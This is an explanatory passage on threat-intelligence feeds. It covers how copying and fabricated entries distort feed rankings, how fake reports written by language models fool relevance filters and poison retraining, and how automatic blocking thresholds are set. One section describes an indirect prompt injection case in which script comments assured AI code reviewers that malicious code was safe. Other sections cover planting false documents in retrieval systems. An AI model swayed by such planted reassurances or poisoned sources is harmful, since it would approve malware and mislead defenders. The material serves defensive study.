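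RandomFeed looked large and up to date, but almost none of its addresses later appeared on other feeds. CopyFeed had more entries than any other feed but never listed one first, and its copying raised the scores of the two feeds it copied.

FeedRank kept both feeds away from the top, but it still ranked RandomFeed 16th, ahead of about a dozen real feeds, which is high for a list of random addresses. RandomFeed's contribution was very high because no other feed had its entries, and this partly made up for its poor graph score.

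The paper suggests different rankings for different purposes. A subscriber who wants to cover the most entries can rank feeds by contribution, after removing those with the lowest graph scores. The five feeds with the highest contribution covered 80 per cent of all entries. The researchers removed the bottom 5 per cent of feeds by graph score, which was enough to exclude RandomFeed. Among about 28 feeds, that is only one or two, so a subscriber facing several invented feeds would have to remove more and guess how many.

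A subscriber who wants early warnings can use the graph score alone. Ranked by that score, RandomFeed came last, but CopyFeed did fairly well because it was only an hour behind the two best feeds and ahead of many others. That ranking is reasonable for speed, but CopyFeed is worthless for corroboration because it adds no evidence of its own.

Rüedlinger, Klauser and colleagues later tested FeedRank in *FeedMeter*, with less favourable results. They collected more than 150 feeds between 2018 and 2022 and calculated FeedRank for two six-month periods. The top feed in both was a blocklist of pornography sites, which ranked first for contribution but only 142nd and 128th for confirmation by other feeds. RandomFeed also combined a high contribution with little confirmation. They concluded that FeedRank favours large feeds, that fake entries could be a problem and that the measure isn't enough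 on its own to detect tampering. Both teams included people from Exeon Analytics and the Swiss defence agency armasuisse, so this criticism didn't come from a competitor.

### Can a feed cheat by being first?

Meier and colleagues admit that many dishonest feeds working together could manipulate FeedRank. One feed could publish invented entries and the others repeat them an hour later. The arrows in FeedRank's graph would then look the same as those around an excellent feed whose discoveries all the other feeds adopt.

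They consider this hard in practice because a subscriber would have to include all the dishonest feeds in the comparison. They also suggest looking for clusters of feeds with many entries in common. But honest feeds form clusters too. The paper's own data contained the group of seven from different providers and two groups whose members shared a provider. So a cluster is a reason to investigate how its members get their data, but not proof that they are cheating.

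Automatic copying could give an attacker the same advantage without any accomplices. The paper's defence against invented entries assumes that other feeds are very unlikely to list them, which is true of random addresses if those feeds investigate for themselves. But in Kaspersky's experiment, other companies adopted all ten invented detections within ten days. Under FeedRank, a feed whose invented entries were copied like this would get credit for listing them first and again when the others "confirmed" them.

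Listing thousands of addresses early, in the hope that some will turn out to be malicious, lowers a feed's graph score because the weight of each arrow depends on the share of the feed's entries that other feeds repeat. Listing an attacker's own discarded servers before anyone else finds them works better, because those entries are both early and correct.

Speed causes another problem. If CopyFeed copied entries within minutes, both the original and the copy would first appear in the same hourly snapshot, and FeedRank couldn't tell which came first. Since the largest feed gets the credit for ties and CopyFeed contains everything from the two feeds it copies, it would take credit for their discoveries. The paper doesn't test this case, but it does propose three remedies for fast copying:

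- FeedRank could take snapshots more often.
- Feed providers could give it new entries privately, shortly before publishing them.
- Providers could add a few harmless, inactive decoy entries and see which other feeds list them.

Decoys give the clearest evidence, because another feed is very unlikely to find a randomly chosen, inactive address on its own. But they are also deliberate false positives, so a provider has to choose items that nobody uses and remove them everywhere if somebody starts using them.

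FeedRank also can't assess a single planted indicator, because it rates whole feeds, not individual entries. One false entry among 50,000 hardly changes a feed's rank, and a good rank may make subscribers more willing to believe the false entry. The researchers suggest a similar graph of individual entries might work, but they didn't build one.

### How much feeds overlap

In the example at the start of this section, two independent feeds would share 37 of their 159 entries, about 23 per cent. Measured overlap between real feeds is usually lower, though the measurements count different things.

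In the FeedMeter data, 77 to 78 per cent of entries were unique. Most of the overlap that Rüedlinger and colleagues could explain came from different versions of one provider's feed or from feeds that combine other feeds. For more than 60 per cent of feeds, over half of the entries they shared with others had already appeared in another feed.

Newer studies also find little overlap. *TIBlender* (2026) collected indicators from social media and compared them with six public feeds. Between 83.0 and 99.6 per cent of the social media indicators were missing from the feed, depending on which feed was compared. Of the 1,126 that matched, TIBlender had only 18.7 per cent before the feeds did. Some of the later posts may have repeated what a feed had already published, in which case they added no evidence.

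*Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025) compared three free domain blocklists with real internet traffic. Two of them had no matches in common. *The CTI Echo Chamber* (Suarez-Roman, Marciori and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13,308 threat reports from two decades and found that overlap between companies was typically low. This may be partly because companies tended to concentrate on particular regions and industries.

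Paid feeds don't seem to overlap much more. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) cites earlier work by Bouwman and colleagues, who had full access to two leading commercial services and found an overlap of 2.5 to 4.0 per cent for the attacker groups that both tracked. The 2026 study takes this as a sign that paid feeds would add little coverage. It could just as well mean that they would add a lot, since each service must supply much that the other lacks.

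*Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (2026) examined 1,853 public collections of YARA rules, which describe patterns that identify malware. It found 8.4 million copies of rules and concluded that most of the content was duplicated. If ten collections contain the same rule, a file that matches it could get ten apparent detections from a rule that one person wrote.

Low overlap between feeds means that most feeds aren't wholesale copies, but it also makes the few matches harder to trust. Suppose feed B concentrates on another region and independently lists only 3 per cent of A's malicious addresses and 0.05 per cent of A's harmless ones. B is 60 times as likely to list a malicious address as a harmless one, so a match would still mean a 97 per cent chance that an address is malicious.

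If B copies 3 per cent of A's entries at random, that chance falls to 54 per cent. In the original example, where B independently found 60 per cent of the malicious addresses, the same amount of copying would lower it only to 90 per cent. The drop is larger when feeds rarely agree independently, because copies then make up more of the agreement.

Low overlap between feeds also makes a corroboration rule less useful. If most indicators appear on only one feed, the rule leaves most real threats unblocked, which gives an operator a reason to accept weak corroboration.

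### Counting origins instead of listings

A safer method is to count the separate investigations behind an indicator. Suppose 203.0.113.7 has five listings:

| Listing | Where the evidence came from | New evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Feed 1 | The provider's own sensor | Yes |
| Feed 2 | The same provider's list for a different product | No |
| Feed 3 | A combined list that includes feed 1 | No |
| Feed 4 | The subscriber's own earlier report | No |
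| Feed 5 | Another organisation's analysis of malware that contacted the address | Yes |

The five listings contain two outside findings. The subscriber's own report is a third piece of evidence, but the scoring system should already have counted it.

This method depends on provenance, which many records lack. Feed providers may also want to hide their sources, because customers have less reason to pay for a feed that mostly repeats free ones. When the origin is missing, a subscriber can compare when entries appear on each feed. If every entry on one feed appeared earlier on another, the later feed is probably a copy. Timing is less useful for feeds that copy only a few entries, or that update too quickly for snapshots to show which entry came first.

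A cautious system could count all listings of unknown origin as one. This would stop copies from raising the score, but it would also discard real agreement between feeds that keep their sources private. An operator could apply the rule only where a high score leads to automatic blocking, and let analysts see the full list of feeds.

Recording origins also helps after a correction. If the provider of feed 1 finds that its sensor logged a forged packet and withdraws the entry, the subscriber can discount feeds 2 and 3 immediately. In a system that counts listings, the total would only fall from five to four.

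## Fabricated threat reports and systems that use language models

Someone can publish a false report on a blog or a social media account, and feeds can then copy it. Many systems automatically collect security news from such places because it often appears there early. Shafee and colleagues cite research that found security flaws mentioned in tweets up to 148 days before the US government's vulnerability database covered them.

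Suppose an attacker publishes a blog post claiming that criminals distribute malware from updates.example, a domain that a harmless company uses for software updates. An automated system would process the post in four steps:

1. A relevance filter checks whether the text is about security and discards it if not.
2. An extraction program finds the domain and records what the post claims about it.
3. A scoring system calculates how much confidence the claim deserves, sometimes with an analyst's help.
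4. The operator adds the accepted text to the data for retraining the filter.

The post should pass the first two steps because it is about security and accuses the domain. Only the third step concerns whether the accusation is true. A system can therefore read a false report correctly and still list a harmless domain.

### Text that only looks relevant

In an early experiment with fake reports, Ranade and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to write plausible threat descriptions from an opening prompt. Shafee and colleagues criticise that study for not measuring how closely its fake reports resembled human writing. They generated their own fakes using public chatbots without extra training.

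They started with 31,281 tweets from 2016 to 2018, of which 11,074 were about security. For each security tweet, a small model picked out the three most influential words, and GPT-4o rewrote the text around them so that it no longer described a security problem. In one example, a notice about a software flaw becomes one about an upgrade. "Remote Code Execution" becomes "Remote Configuration Expansion", which has the same initials, and the severity score becomes a performance rating. Three security professionals then each checked a third of the texts and rejected a total of 1,340 that didn't resemble security writing, which left 9,734.

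The team tested a specialised neural network, trained on tweets, and two general chatbots. Each had to decide whether the texts were related to security. None were, so every "yes" was a false positive. The team also made fakes from extracts of threat reports published between 2020 and 2024.

| Classifier | Tweets, first attempt | Tweets, refined instructions | Report extracts, all lengths | Longer extracts only |
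|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised network | 87% | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 75% | 81% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 51% | 68% | 74% | 69% |

The longer extracts had 256 to 1,000 characters, about a paragraph, so the test doesn't show how the classifiers would handle a whole report. The 97 per cent rate for tweets excludes the texts that the professionals rejected, and falls to 85 per cent if those count as failures. The results may overstate the chatbots' resistance, because the team refined its instructions to GPT-4o until more than 80 per cent of the texts fooled the specialised network. An attacker who refined them against a chatbot might fool it more often.

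Raising the specialised network's threshold wouldn't have solved the problem. The team mixed the real security posts with 5,000 ordinary posts and 5,000 fakes. A randomly chosen real post scored higher than a randomly chosen other text only 52 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. The network presumably handled the ordinary posts well. If it ranked real posts above ordinary ones 95 per cent of the time, it must have ranked them above fakes only about 10 per cent of the time. Fakes would then usually have scored higher than real posts, although the team made small changes and did not try to maximise the network's confidence.

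The test measured whether a classifier accepted text as security-related, so none of these figures is an indicator's confidence score. The paper describes a scoring stage but doesn't test it. A notice about a software upgrade may not contain an address or domain to extract, in which case it wastes an analyst's time without planting an indicator. The false post about updates.example wouldn't need this kind of disguise.

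### Flooding the filter with variations

The flooding test by Shafee and colleagues used something closer to that kind of false post. GPT-3.5 wrote ten paraphrases of each real security post, and the specialised network accepted 97,865 of the 110,740 paraphrases, or 88 per cent. On average, each real post therefore produced about nine accepted paraphrases, which a system that counts posts could wrongly treat as corroboration.

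The team also made 23,547 posts by replacing the names of companies, products and types of attack with others of the same kind. A warning about one company's product could become a false warning about another's. The network accepted 82 per cent of these posts, which was technically correct because they were still about security.

The test covered only the filter, so it didn't measure how much longer analysts took or how many real warnings they missed. Shafee and colleagues recommend checking claims against vulnerability databases and looking at an account's age and posting habits. They concede that fact-checking is not enough against paraphrases, which remain plausible and don't match the original word for word.

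### What current models extract

In the survey by Vasan and colleagues, only 3 of 18 practitioners named language models among their main ways of turning logs into threat intelligence, compared with 15 who named scripts and 13 who named manual analysis. Fifteen thought that AI could help to filter noisy logs, but 16 doubted that it would do so reliably. The survey covered organisations' own logs, so it doesn't show how many feeds use language models to read blogs.

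The same study, published in September 2026, tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 on evidence from 49 malware samples and five recreated attacks. The models separated malicious indicators from normal activity better than fixed rules did, but they found only a fraction of the indicators that analysts had labelled. They also had trouble supporting every claim with evidence, and telling a victim's systems from the attacker's when removing the victim's details from a report. The same mistake during extraction could put a victim's server on a feed as the attacker's.

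All three models could write STIX files that preserved the findings they received, so correct formatting isn't evidence that a record's contents are right. Vasan and colleagues conclude that an analyst needs to review every step. Their tests didn't include anyone trying to deceive the models.

Another difficulty is that published reports mention much that isn't part of the attack they describe. In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025) gave 350 reports, averaging about 3,000 words, to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2. The models had to list the software flaws that the attackers had exploited. Without examples to follow, they were right about only 67 to 72 per cent of the flaws they listed. Mezzi and colleagues blame background material, such as details of a group's earlier campaigns. These models are now old, but an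 attacker might exploit the same weakness simply by mentioning a harmless domain in passing in an otherwise accurate report.

### ARBITRA and arguments between models

*ARBITRA* (Jin and Shin, 2026) presents a system meant to make extraction harder to mislead. The system reads a whole report and lists the attackers' techniques, using names from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods. Three language models, each trained to look for a different kind of evidence, propose their own lists. The system accepts any technique that all three propose. For each other proposed technique, the models write arguments for and against it, and a fourth model rates every argument from 0 to 1.

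A formula called DF-QuAD combines the ratings. In the simplest case, where no argument has a reply, it works like this:

support = 1 − (1 − first rating) × (1 − second rating) × …

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (support − opposition)

ARBITRA calculates opposition the same way as support and accepts a technique if the score is at least 0.5. One supporting argument rated 0.8 and one opposing argument rated 0.4 give a score of 0.7. The formula treats arguments as separate evidence, so two supporting arguments each rated 0.5 combine to 0.75 even if both rely on the same false sentence.

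Jin and Shin tested the system on 31 reports and then on three altered versions of them. They inserted false statements about techniques in one version, mixed in sentences from unrelated reports in another, and in the third reworded the real evidence to remove familiar terms. In the table, precision is the share of listed techniques that are correct, and recall is the share of correct techniques that the system listed.

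| Version of the reports | ARBITRA precision | ARBITRA recall | GPT-5.5 precision | GPT-5.5 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72% | 64% | 34% | 56% |
| False statements inserted | 66% | 58% | 27% | 51% |
| Unrelated reports mixed in | 66% | 55% | 28% | 50% |
| Real evidence reworded | 70% | 55% | 32% | 51% |

According to Jin and Shin, precision fell by an average of 7 per cent for ARBITRA and 14 per cent for GPT-5.5, but these are relative changes from very different starting points. In percentage points, ARBITRA lost slightly more precision than GPT-5.5 (about 5.0 points to 4.7) and more recall (7.8 to 5.2). It did better on the altered reports mainly because it had been more accurate on the originals.

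The arguments between models may not explain much of the relative stability either. Single models with similar training lost between 7.5 and 10.4 per cent of their precision. On a second set of 34 unaltered reports, ARBITRA was again more precise than GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 found more of the correct labels and had the better combined result.

If all three models accept a false statement, it never reaches the argument stage. The test also used alterations that were not designed specifically to defeat ARBITRA. The system extracts techniques, not addresses or domains. It checks whether a report supports a claim, not whether the report is genuine, so a consistent but wholly invented report could pass.

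### Instructions hidden in the evidence

An attacker can also put instructions or reassurances for the model in material it will read, a technique called indirect prompt injection. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes a March 2026 case on Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' small programs on the company's network. One script contained thousands of lines of comments, which are notes that a computer ignores when it runs a program. The comments assured AI reviewers, in several languages, that the code was legitimate and safe.

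Cloudflare then added similar comments to 100 scripts that it had confirmed as malicious or abusive, and tested seven unnamed models on them in 18,400 calls. Twenty comments reduced detection for two of the models. The larger drop was from 90 to 67 per cent, for a fast, cheap model. Detection rose for four models and stayed the same for one. With 1,000 comments, five of the seven models detected more scripts than they had without any, because the repeated reassurances looked suspicious.

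Cloudflare found the comments most effective when they made up less than 1 per cent of a file. Average detection was then 53 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for the original scripts. When comments made up more than a quarter of the file, detection reached 98 per cent or more. But the size of the files probably explains much of this difference, as Cloudflare's own figures suggest:

| File size | Scripts | No added comments | 1 comment | 20 comments |
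|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94% | 94% | 99% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 71% | 65% | 64% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70% | 70% | 73% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 18% | 14% | 12% |

A few comments make up less than 1 per cent of a file only if the file is fairly large, and the models missed most of the largest files even without the comments. Within each size group, the largest drop in detection from adding 20 comments was about 7 percentage points, in a group of three scripts. Hiding malicious code among megabytes of ordinary library code worked far better than adding comments that it was safe.

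Cloudflare recommends removing comments before a model reads the code, which is easy and doesn't change what the program does. A system that reads threat reports can't remove the prose in the same way, because it contains the evidence. Cloudflare also found that some models returned garbled text or refused to answer when a script contained 1,000 or more comments. If a pipeline treats a missing verdict as approval, an attacker can get a malicious script approved without making the model misclassify it.

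The test included no harmless scripts, so it does not give a false-positive rate or show whether an attacker could make someone else's harmless code look malicious by filling it with such comments.

### AuthRank and the credibility of sources

Some defences judge the source of a text instead of its wording. *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems* (2018) proposes a classifier to estimate the reputation of Reddit posts before an AI system uses them. *AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) applies a related idea to language models that search a collection of documents before answering a question.

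AuthRank first builds a network of documents. A language model compares pairs of similar documents and rates from 0 to 1 how far the later one continues the discussion in the earlier one. This rating becomes the weight of a link to the earlier document. AuthRank then runs PageRank on these links, as FeedRank does for feeds, and adjusts the result for age and author:

decayed rank = PageRank × (1 − 0.01 × months beyond a chosen age)

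total = decayed rank + average decayed rank of the author's earlier documents

AuthRank = (total − lowest total) ÷ (highest total − lowest total)

The last step always gives the top document a score of 1 and the bottom one 0. A score of 0.9 is therefore relative to the other documents in the collection and doesn't mean the document has a 90 per cent chance of being true.

When someone asks a question, the system finds twice as many relevant passages as it needs and keeps the half with the highest AuthRank. It then gives the language model those passages with their scores and instructs it to take the scores into account. On a general question-answering test with one to five false documents per question, this improved accuracy by about 10 to 15 per cent in most cases.

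Jia and colleagues also built a collection of about 300 excerpts from security reports, news and Wikipedia. They asked five questions about well-known hacking groups and planted ten false passages for each.

| Question | True answer | Planted answer | Best true source | Best planted source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cozy Bear's affiliation | Russia | China | 0.92 | 0.31 | Correct |
| Fancy Bear's nature | State-sponsored | Independent firm | 0.87 | 0.29 | Correct |
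| Lazarus Group's targets | Finance and cryptocurrency | Education and open-source software | 0.85 | 0.33 | Correct |
| Scattered Spider's purpose | Crime | Security testing for companies | None found | 0.22 | No answer |
| Meaning of "Scattered Spider" | A criminal group | A desert spider | 0.94 | 0.25 | Correct |

In the fourth case, the search returned only planted passages, and the model declined to answer because none had a high score. The other four were fairly easy, since years of earlier coverage supported the true answers.

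New infrastructure is a harder test because nobody has written about it yet. To imitate an attacker preparing for a malware campaign, the team invented a blog post declaring a domain benign. The post mentioned that no product on VirusTotal had flagged the domain, which may be true of any unused domain. Without AuthRank, the model called the domain benign. With AuthRank, which gave the post a score of 0.05, the model answered that it didn't know.

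A true first report about the same domain could get an equally low score. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this but didn't measure how often AuthRank suppresses genuine new reports. AuthRank gives authors credit for earlier work, which helps established companies but not an unknown researcher who finds something first.

The tests also assumed an attacker who didn't know about AuthRank. One who did could publish a series of fake posts that build on each other, much like the cooperating feeds that could deceive FeedRank. Even without such a series, fake documents that mixed in accurate facts sometimes became linked to genuine ones. Jia and colleagues suggest giving initial credibility only to a small group of verified authors, or requiring several authors to agree, but agreement would help only if the authors were independent.

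### Whether a model's confidence can be trusted

Calibration matters because a pipeline may use a model's confidence to decide whether to accept what the model extracts. Mezzi and colleagues measured GPT-4o's calibration on their collection of reports, using the probabilities it assigned to the pieces of text in its answer rather than a confidence level it stated in words.

Their main measure was expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that are correct. The gap is calculated separately for groups of answers with similar confidence, and larger groups count for more in the average. A perfectly calibrated model has an error of 0. A model that gave every answer with 95 per cent confidence and got 67 per cent of them right would have an error of 0.28.

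| Extracted item | Instructions only | With examples | After extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Hacking group | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Software flaw | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Attack method | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

Giving the model examples made calibration worse for all four items, and extra training improved it only for software flaws. Mezzi and colleagues conclude that the models are overconfident. This may be partly because these probabilities measure how predictable the text of an answer is. Once a model starts to copy a flaw's identification number from a report, the remaining digits are almost certain, even if the attackers never used that flaw.

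These results cover one older model and don't show whether a confidence level stated in words would be more reliable. Cloudflare recorded high, medium or low confidence with each verdict in its 2026 test, but didn't publish how often each level was right. Under the STIX conversion tables, a pipeline could turn a model's "high" into a confidence of 85. There is no evidence behind that number unless somebody has checked how often the model's "high" answers are correct.

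Even a well-calibrated model would supply only part of an indicator's confidence. Suppose such a model is 95 per cent sure that a blog accuses the domain updates.example. If half of that blog's accusations are false, the chance that the blog made this accusation and that it is true is about 48 per cent. A pipeline that publishes 95 as the domain's confidence score leaves out the blog's reliability.

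### Retraining on fake text

False text can do lasting damage if an operator uses it to retrain the relevance filter. Shafee and colleagues tested this with the 9,402 fake texts that had fooled the specialised network. They labelled these texts as security-related, added them to the network's training data over seven rounds and retrained the network each time. The third column of the table is based on the assumption that the training data still contained all 11,074 real security posts.

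| Round | Fake texts added so far | Share of security-related examples that were fake | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 4% | 94% | 93% |
| 3 | 4,500 | 29% | 91% | 90% |
| 4 | 6,000 | 35% | 85% | 85% |
| 6 | 8,734 | 44% | 75% | 65% |
| 7 | 9,402 | 46% | 69% | 49% |

By the end, the filter missed about half of the real security posts, which would help an attacker keep a genuine warning from reaching analysts. But this took a lot of fake text. Recall was still 90 per cent after 4,500 fakes, when more than a quarter of the security-related examples were false. The last 668 fakes reduced recall by 16 percentage points, more than the first 6,000 had. The paper reports only one result per round, so some of that drop may be due to chance.

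The test also assumed that analysts would approve all 9,402 texts as genuine. The professionals who reviewed them knew they were fake and judged only whether they resembled security writing. An analyst looking for threats might well reject a notice about a software upgrade. But Jia and colleagues cite a study which concluded that people can't distinguish generated threat intelligence from the real thing, whatever their background. The retraining test shows how much damage the fakes could do after a failed review, but not how often reviews fail.

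Shafee and colleagues acknowledge that the attack may not work if an outside supplier trains the filter on carefully selected data from other sources. An operator that trains its own filter could use only texts whose claims someone has checked. The filter would then take longer to learn the names of new products and attacks, and might miss some of the early warnings that operators read social media to find.

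## Deciding when a high score may trigger automatic blocking

An operator who subscribes to a feed usually can't check the packets, files or blog posts behind an entry, but can choose how the firewall treats the listed item. The best choice depends on how likely the item is to be malicious and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### The cost of each mistake

Suppose an indicator has a probability p of being malicious. Leaving it unblocked costs M if it is malicious, and blocking it costs F if it is harmless. On average, leaving it alone costs p × M and blocking it costs (1 − p) × F. Blocking is cheaper when

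(1 − p) × F < p × M

which is the same as

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a wrongful block costs $10,000 and a missed threat costs $2,000, blocking costs less on average when p, the probability that the threat is real, exceeds 10,000 ÷ 12,000, or about 83 per cent. At 90 per cent, blocking costs $1,000 and not blocking costs $1,800. At 75 per cent, blocking costs $2,500 and not blocking costs $1,500.

An operator can't simply set the enforcement threshold at 83, though, unless the feed's scores are well calibrated.

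F also varies greatly from one item to another. The amounts below are invented, but the differences between them are realistic.

| Item | F | M | Block if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| An address that nobody in the organisation has ever contacted | $100 | $2,000 | 5% |
| An ordinary business website | $10,000 | $2,000 | 83% |
| The payroll provider's server | $100,000 | $2,000 | 98% |

The first row is the idea behind a method from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL). *Applying "Low-Regret" Methodology for Response to Indicators* (Frick, 2021) calls a block "low-regret" if it is extremely unlikely to disrupt operations even when the intelligence is wrong. After removing obvious false positives, the system searches the organisation's records for past contact with each remaining indicator, and blocks the indicator if it finds none. In APL's pilot work, up to 99 per cent of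 the remaining indicators passed this test. Johns Hopkins APL (2018) had already recommended unconfirmed threats that could be blocked with little downside as the best place to add automation.

The method counts only harm to the organisation that does the blocking. If an attacker gets a small company's mail server listed on a feed, thousands of subscribers that have never dealt with the company could block it with almost no harm to themselves, and the company could no longer email any of them. An organisation also can't tell from past records which suppliers it will need next week.

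### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose a feed has 1,000 entries above the enforcement threshold and 980 of them are malicious, which gives a precision of 98 per cent. An attacker then plants 50 harmless items above the threshold, lowering precision to 980 out of 1,050, or 93 per cent. That is still well above 83 per cent, so an operator who watches only the average would keep blocking all 1,050 entries.

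That decision would be right if the 50 planted entries were ordinary mistakes, but the attacker chooses whom to harm and could pick items that cost $100,000 each to block.

| | Before the attack | 50 ordinary items | 50 costly items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98% | 93% | 93% |
| Losses prevented | $1.96 million | $1.96 million | $1.96 million |
| Cost of wrongful blocks | $0.2 million | $0.7 million | $5.2 million |
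| Net result | $1.76 million | $1.26 million | −$3.24 million |

Automatic blocking starts to lose money once the planted items cost more than $35,200 each on average, although precision stays the same.

The average also overstates p for the items an attacker is most likely to choose. Suppose only 10 of the 980 malicious entries, and none of the feed's 20 honest mistakes, involve services the organisation depends on, such as a supplier's hacked website. If all 50 planted entries target such services, only 10 of the 60 entries for them (17 per cent) are malicious. An operator therefore needs to measure accuracy separately for these services.

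### Separate thresholds by type and service

Automatic blocking needs particular care when IP addresses are shared. A single address in the older IPv4 system may represent hundreds or even thousands of users, according to Giotsas and Fayed's *One IP address, many users*. Hsu's *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (2026) found that this large-scale sharing is increasing and is particularly common in some smaller countries. It is much rarer in the newer IPv6 system. A threshold for blocking addresses that works well in one country may therefore cut off far more people in another.

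The number of domains hosted at a server's address varies just as much. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) matched several blocklists against records of which domains each address hosts, and found that almost half of the matched addresses hosted a single domain and fewer than 10 per cent hosted more than 100. A system could look up how many domains an address hosts before blocking it, and send addresses with many domains to an analyst.

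For domains, the best evidence comes from customers' complaints. *Indicator of Benignity* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines six years of complaints to a large security vendor whose detections feed the firewalls of more than 65,000 organisations. The vendor accepted 98 per cent of the 123,491 complaints. Some of the domains in the accepted complaints had been malicious when the vendor detected them, but their owners had cleaned them up before the complaint.

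The web-hosting service weebly.com accounted for 2,125 complaints, compared with 146 for the next domain. Each customer has its own subdomain, so blocking all of weebly.com because of one customer would also block all the others.

How a domain is detected also matters. The vendor's general-purpose detectors flagged about 5,000 domains a day and led to 8,154 accepted complaints, while its detector for machine-generated names flagged about 11 million a day and led to only 1,114. People rarely try to visit machine-generated names, so they would not notice many of that detector's mistakes. Even so, the gap is large enough to justify a higher threshold for the general-purpose detectors.

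### Human review and the time it takes

Review makes most sense for items with a high F, because a few hours of an analyst's time cost much less than cutting off the payroll provider. Analysts can't review everything, since the vendor that Liu and colleagues studied detects 1.6 million new malicious domains a day. Frick recommends that analysts supervise the automated process and correct its mistakes. He reports that this was more efficient in pilots than reviewing every indicator first, but gives no figures for the comparison.

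GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* explains that the company, which hosts software projects, publishes warnings about malicious software packages without human review because a package can steal passwords as soon as someone installs it. Human curators still check GitHub's reviewed advisories on ordinary software flaws, where accurate details matter more than speed. The malware warnings alert users who have opted in and don't block anything, so a false warning does less harm than a wrongful block would.

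Review gives real attackers more time, but how much this matters depends on how long the list has already taken to find the threat. The table shows how four hours of review would lengthen some measured delays. The first four delays come from *A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains* (2022) and the last from *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025).

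| List and type of phishing site | Median delay | Increase from four hours of review |
|---|---|---|
| Google Safe Browsing, self-hosted sites | 51 minutes | 471% |
| Google Safe Browsing, free web hosts | 6 hours | 67% |
| PhishTank, free web hosts | 7 hours | 57% |
| OpenPhish, free web hosts | 13 hours | 31% |
| Anti-Phishing Working Group, phishing domains | 42 days | 0.4% |

The last figure may include time before a domain's owner or a hacker began misusing it. But the difference is so large that the same review could make a fast list useless while hardly affecting a slow one.

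The harm caused by waiting for review also depends on how long the threat lasts. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025) found that domains in text-message scams stayed active for a median of 118 days, while an earlier study that it cites found a median of about half an hour. Four hours of review would make little difference for a domain that lasts for months, and none for one that disappears before even the fastest list finds it. Review does the most harm with threats that last from a few hours to a few days.

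Manual checks can also take much longer than four hours. *PhishLumos* (2025) describes a system that writes blocking rules for whole phishing campaigns. Its rules came a median of eight days before experts at JPCERT/CC, a Japanese incident response team, verified the sites. The system also found 77,391 URLs that weren't in the original data, but only 80.5 per cent of them were later flagged by at least one security engine on VirusTotal. Some of the rest may be malicious sites that hide from scanners, but without better evidence, the result falls just short of the 83 per cent threshold.

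Automation cut the time needed to block malicious domains from three days to three minutes in a pilot with US state governments, according to WorkScoop's *Automated cyberthreat intelligence pilot reduced states' response times to minutes*. This is a strong argument for automating blocks that would do little harm if mistaken, but speed alone doesn't show how many of the blocks were right.

### Short-lived and partial blocks

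An operator can avoid some of this delay by blocking an item immediately and reviewing it while the block is in force. Shortening the block reduces both the harm it does if it is wrong and the harm it prevents if it is right. If both fall by the same proportion, the threshold stays the same.

A short block helps more when most of the harm comes early. Suppose a wrongful block costs $1,000 a day, and a real threat would cause $2,000 in harm over ten days, half of it on the first day. A ten-day block has an F of $10,000 and an M of $2,000, so it is worthwhile only when p exceeds 83 per cent. A one-day block has an F and an M of $1,000 each, which lowers the threshold to 50 per cent. An analyst can use that day to decide whether to extend the block.

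Automatic expiry also limits mistakes that nobody reports. In the data from Liu and colleagues, about 10 per cent of customer complaints came within a week of detection and half came within 120 days, so a seven-day block would have ended before most of them arrived.

Letting blocks expire also unblocks real threats, since 83.3 per cent of the domains in the text-message study were still active after ten days. The operator therefore has to renew some blocks, but each renewal has to be backed by evidence as strong as the original block required, because an attacker can forge a sighting.

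A partial block restricts only some traffic. The operator can block one URL instead of a whole domain, show users a warning page, or exempt the few machines that need the service. Many of the customers in the complaints data couldn't send email or make internet calls because of a block on the domain, often after someone had hacked its website. Blocking only the web pages would have left email and calls working.

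Attackers can still exploit a short block by timing it well. Blocking a shop for one day, for example, does much more damage on its busiest day of the year.

### Limits on new blocks from one source

GitHub limits how many malware advisories a single import can create. If an import exceeds the limit, the system publishes none of its advisories and alerts staff with the exact number, because an unusually large import may mean something is wrong with the source.

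A limit on the number of records imported each day can stop a flood of false entries, but an attacker can avoid it by adding fewer. GitHub's Dependabot lead writes in Help Net Security that the company catalogued about 18 malicious packages a day from npm, the JavaScript package registry, in the year to May 2026. If an importer with that volume set its limit at five times the usual number, or 90 a day, an attacker could add 50 entries on a normal day without reaching it. GitHub hasn't published its actual limit. It also looks for unusual patterns in the volume and form of incoming records, which might catch some attacks that stay below the limit.

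Stopping the whole import gives attackers another opportunity: they could flood a source with junk so that the importer keeps stopping and a real malicious package goes unreported. Separate limits for each contributor would reduce this risk, provided the attacker can't easily open new accounts.

An operator could also limit the total cost of new blocks instead of their number. A daily limit of $100,000 would allow ten blocks that might each cost $10,000, or one that might cost $100,000. A cost limit is closer to what the operator wants to control, but it requires a reasonable estimate of F for every item.

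### How attackers get onto allowlists

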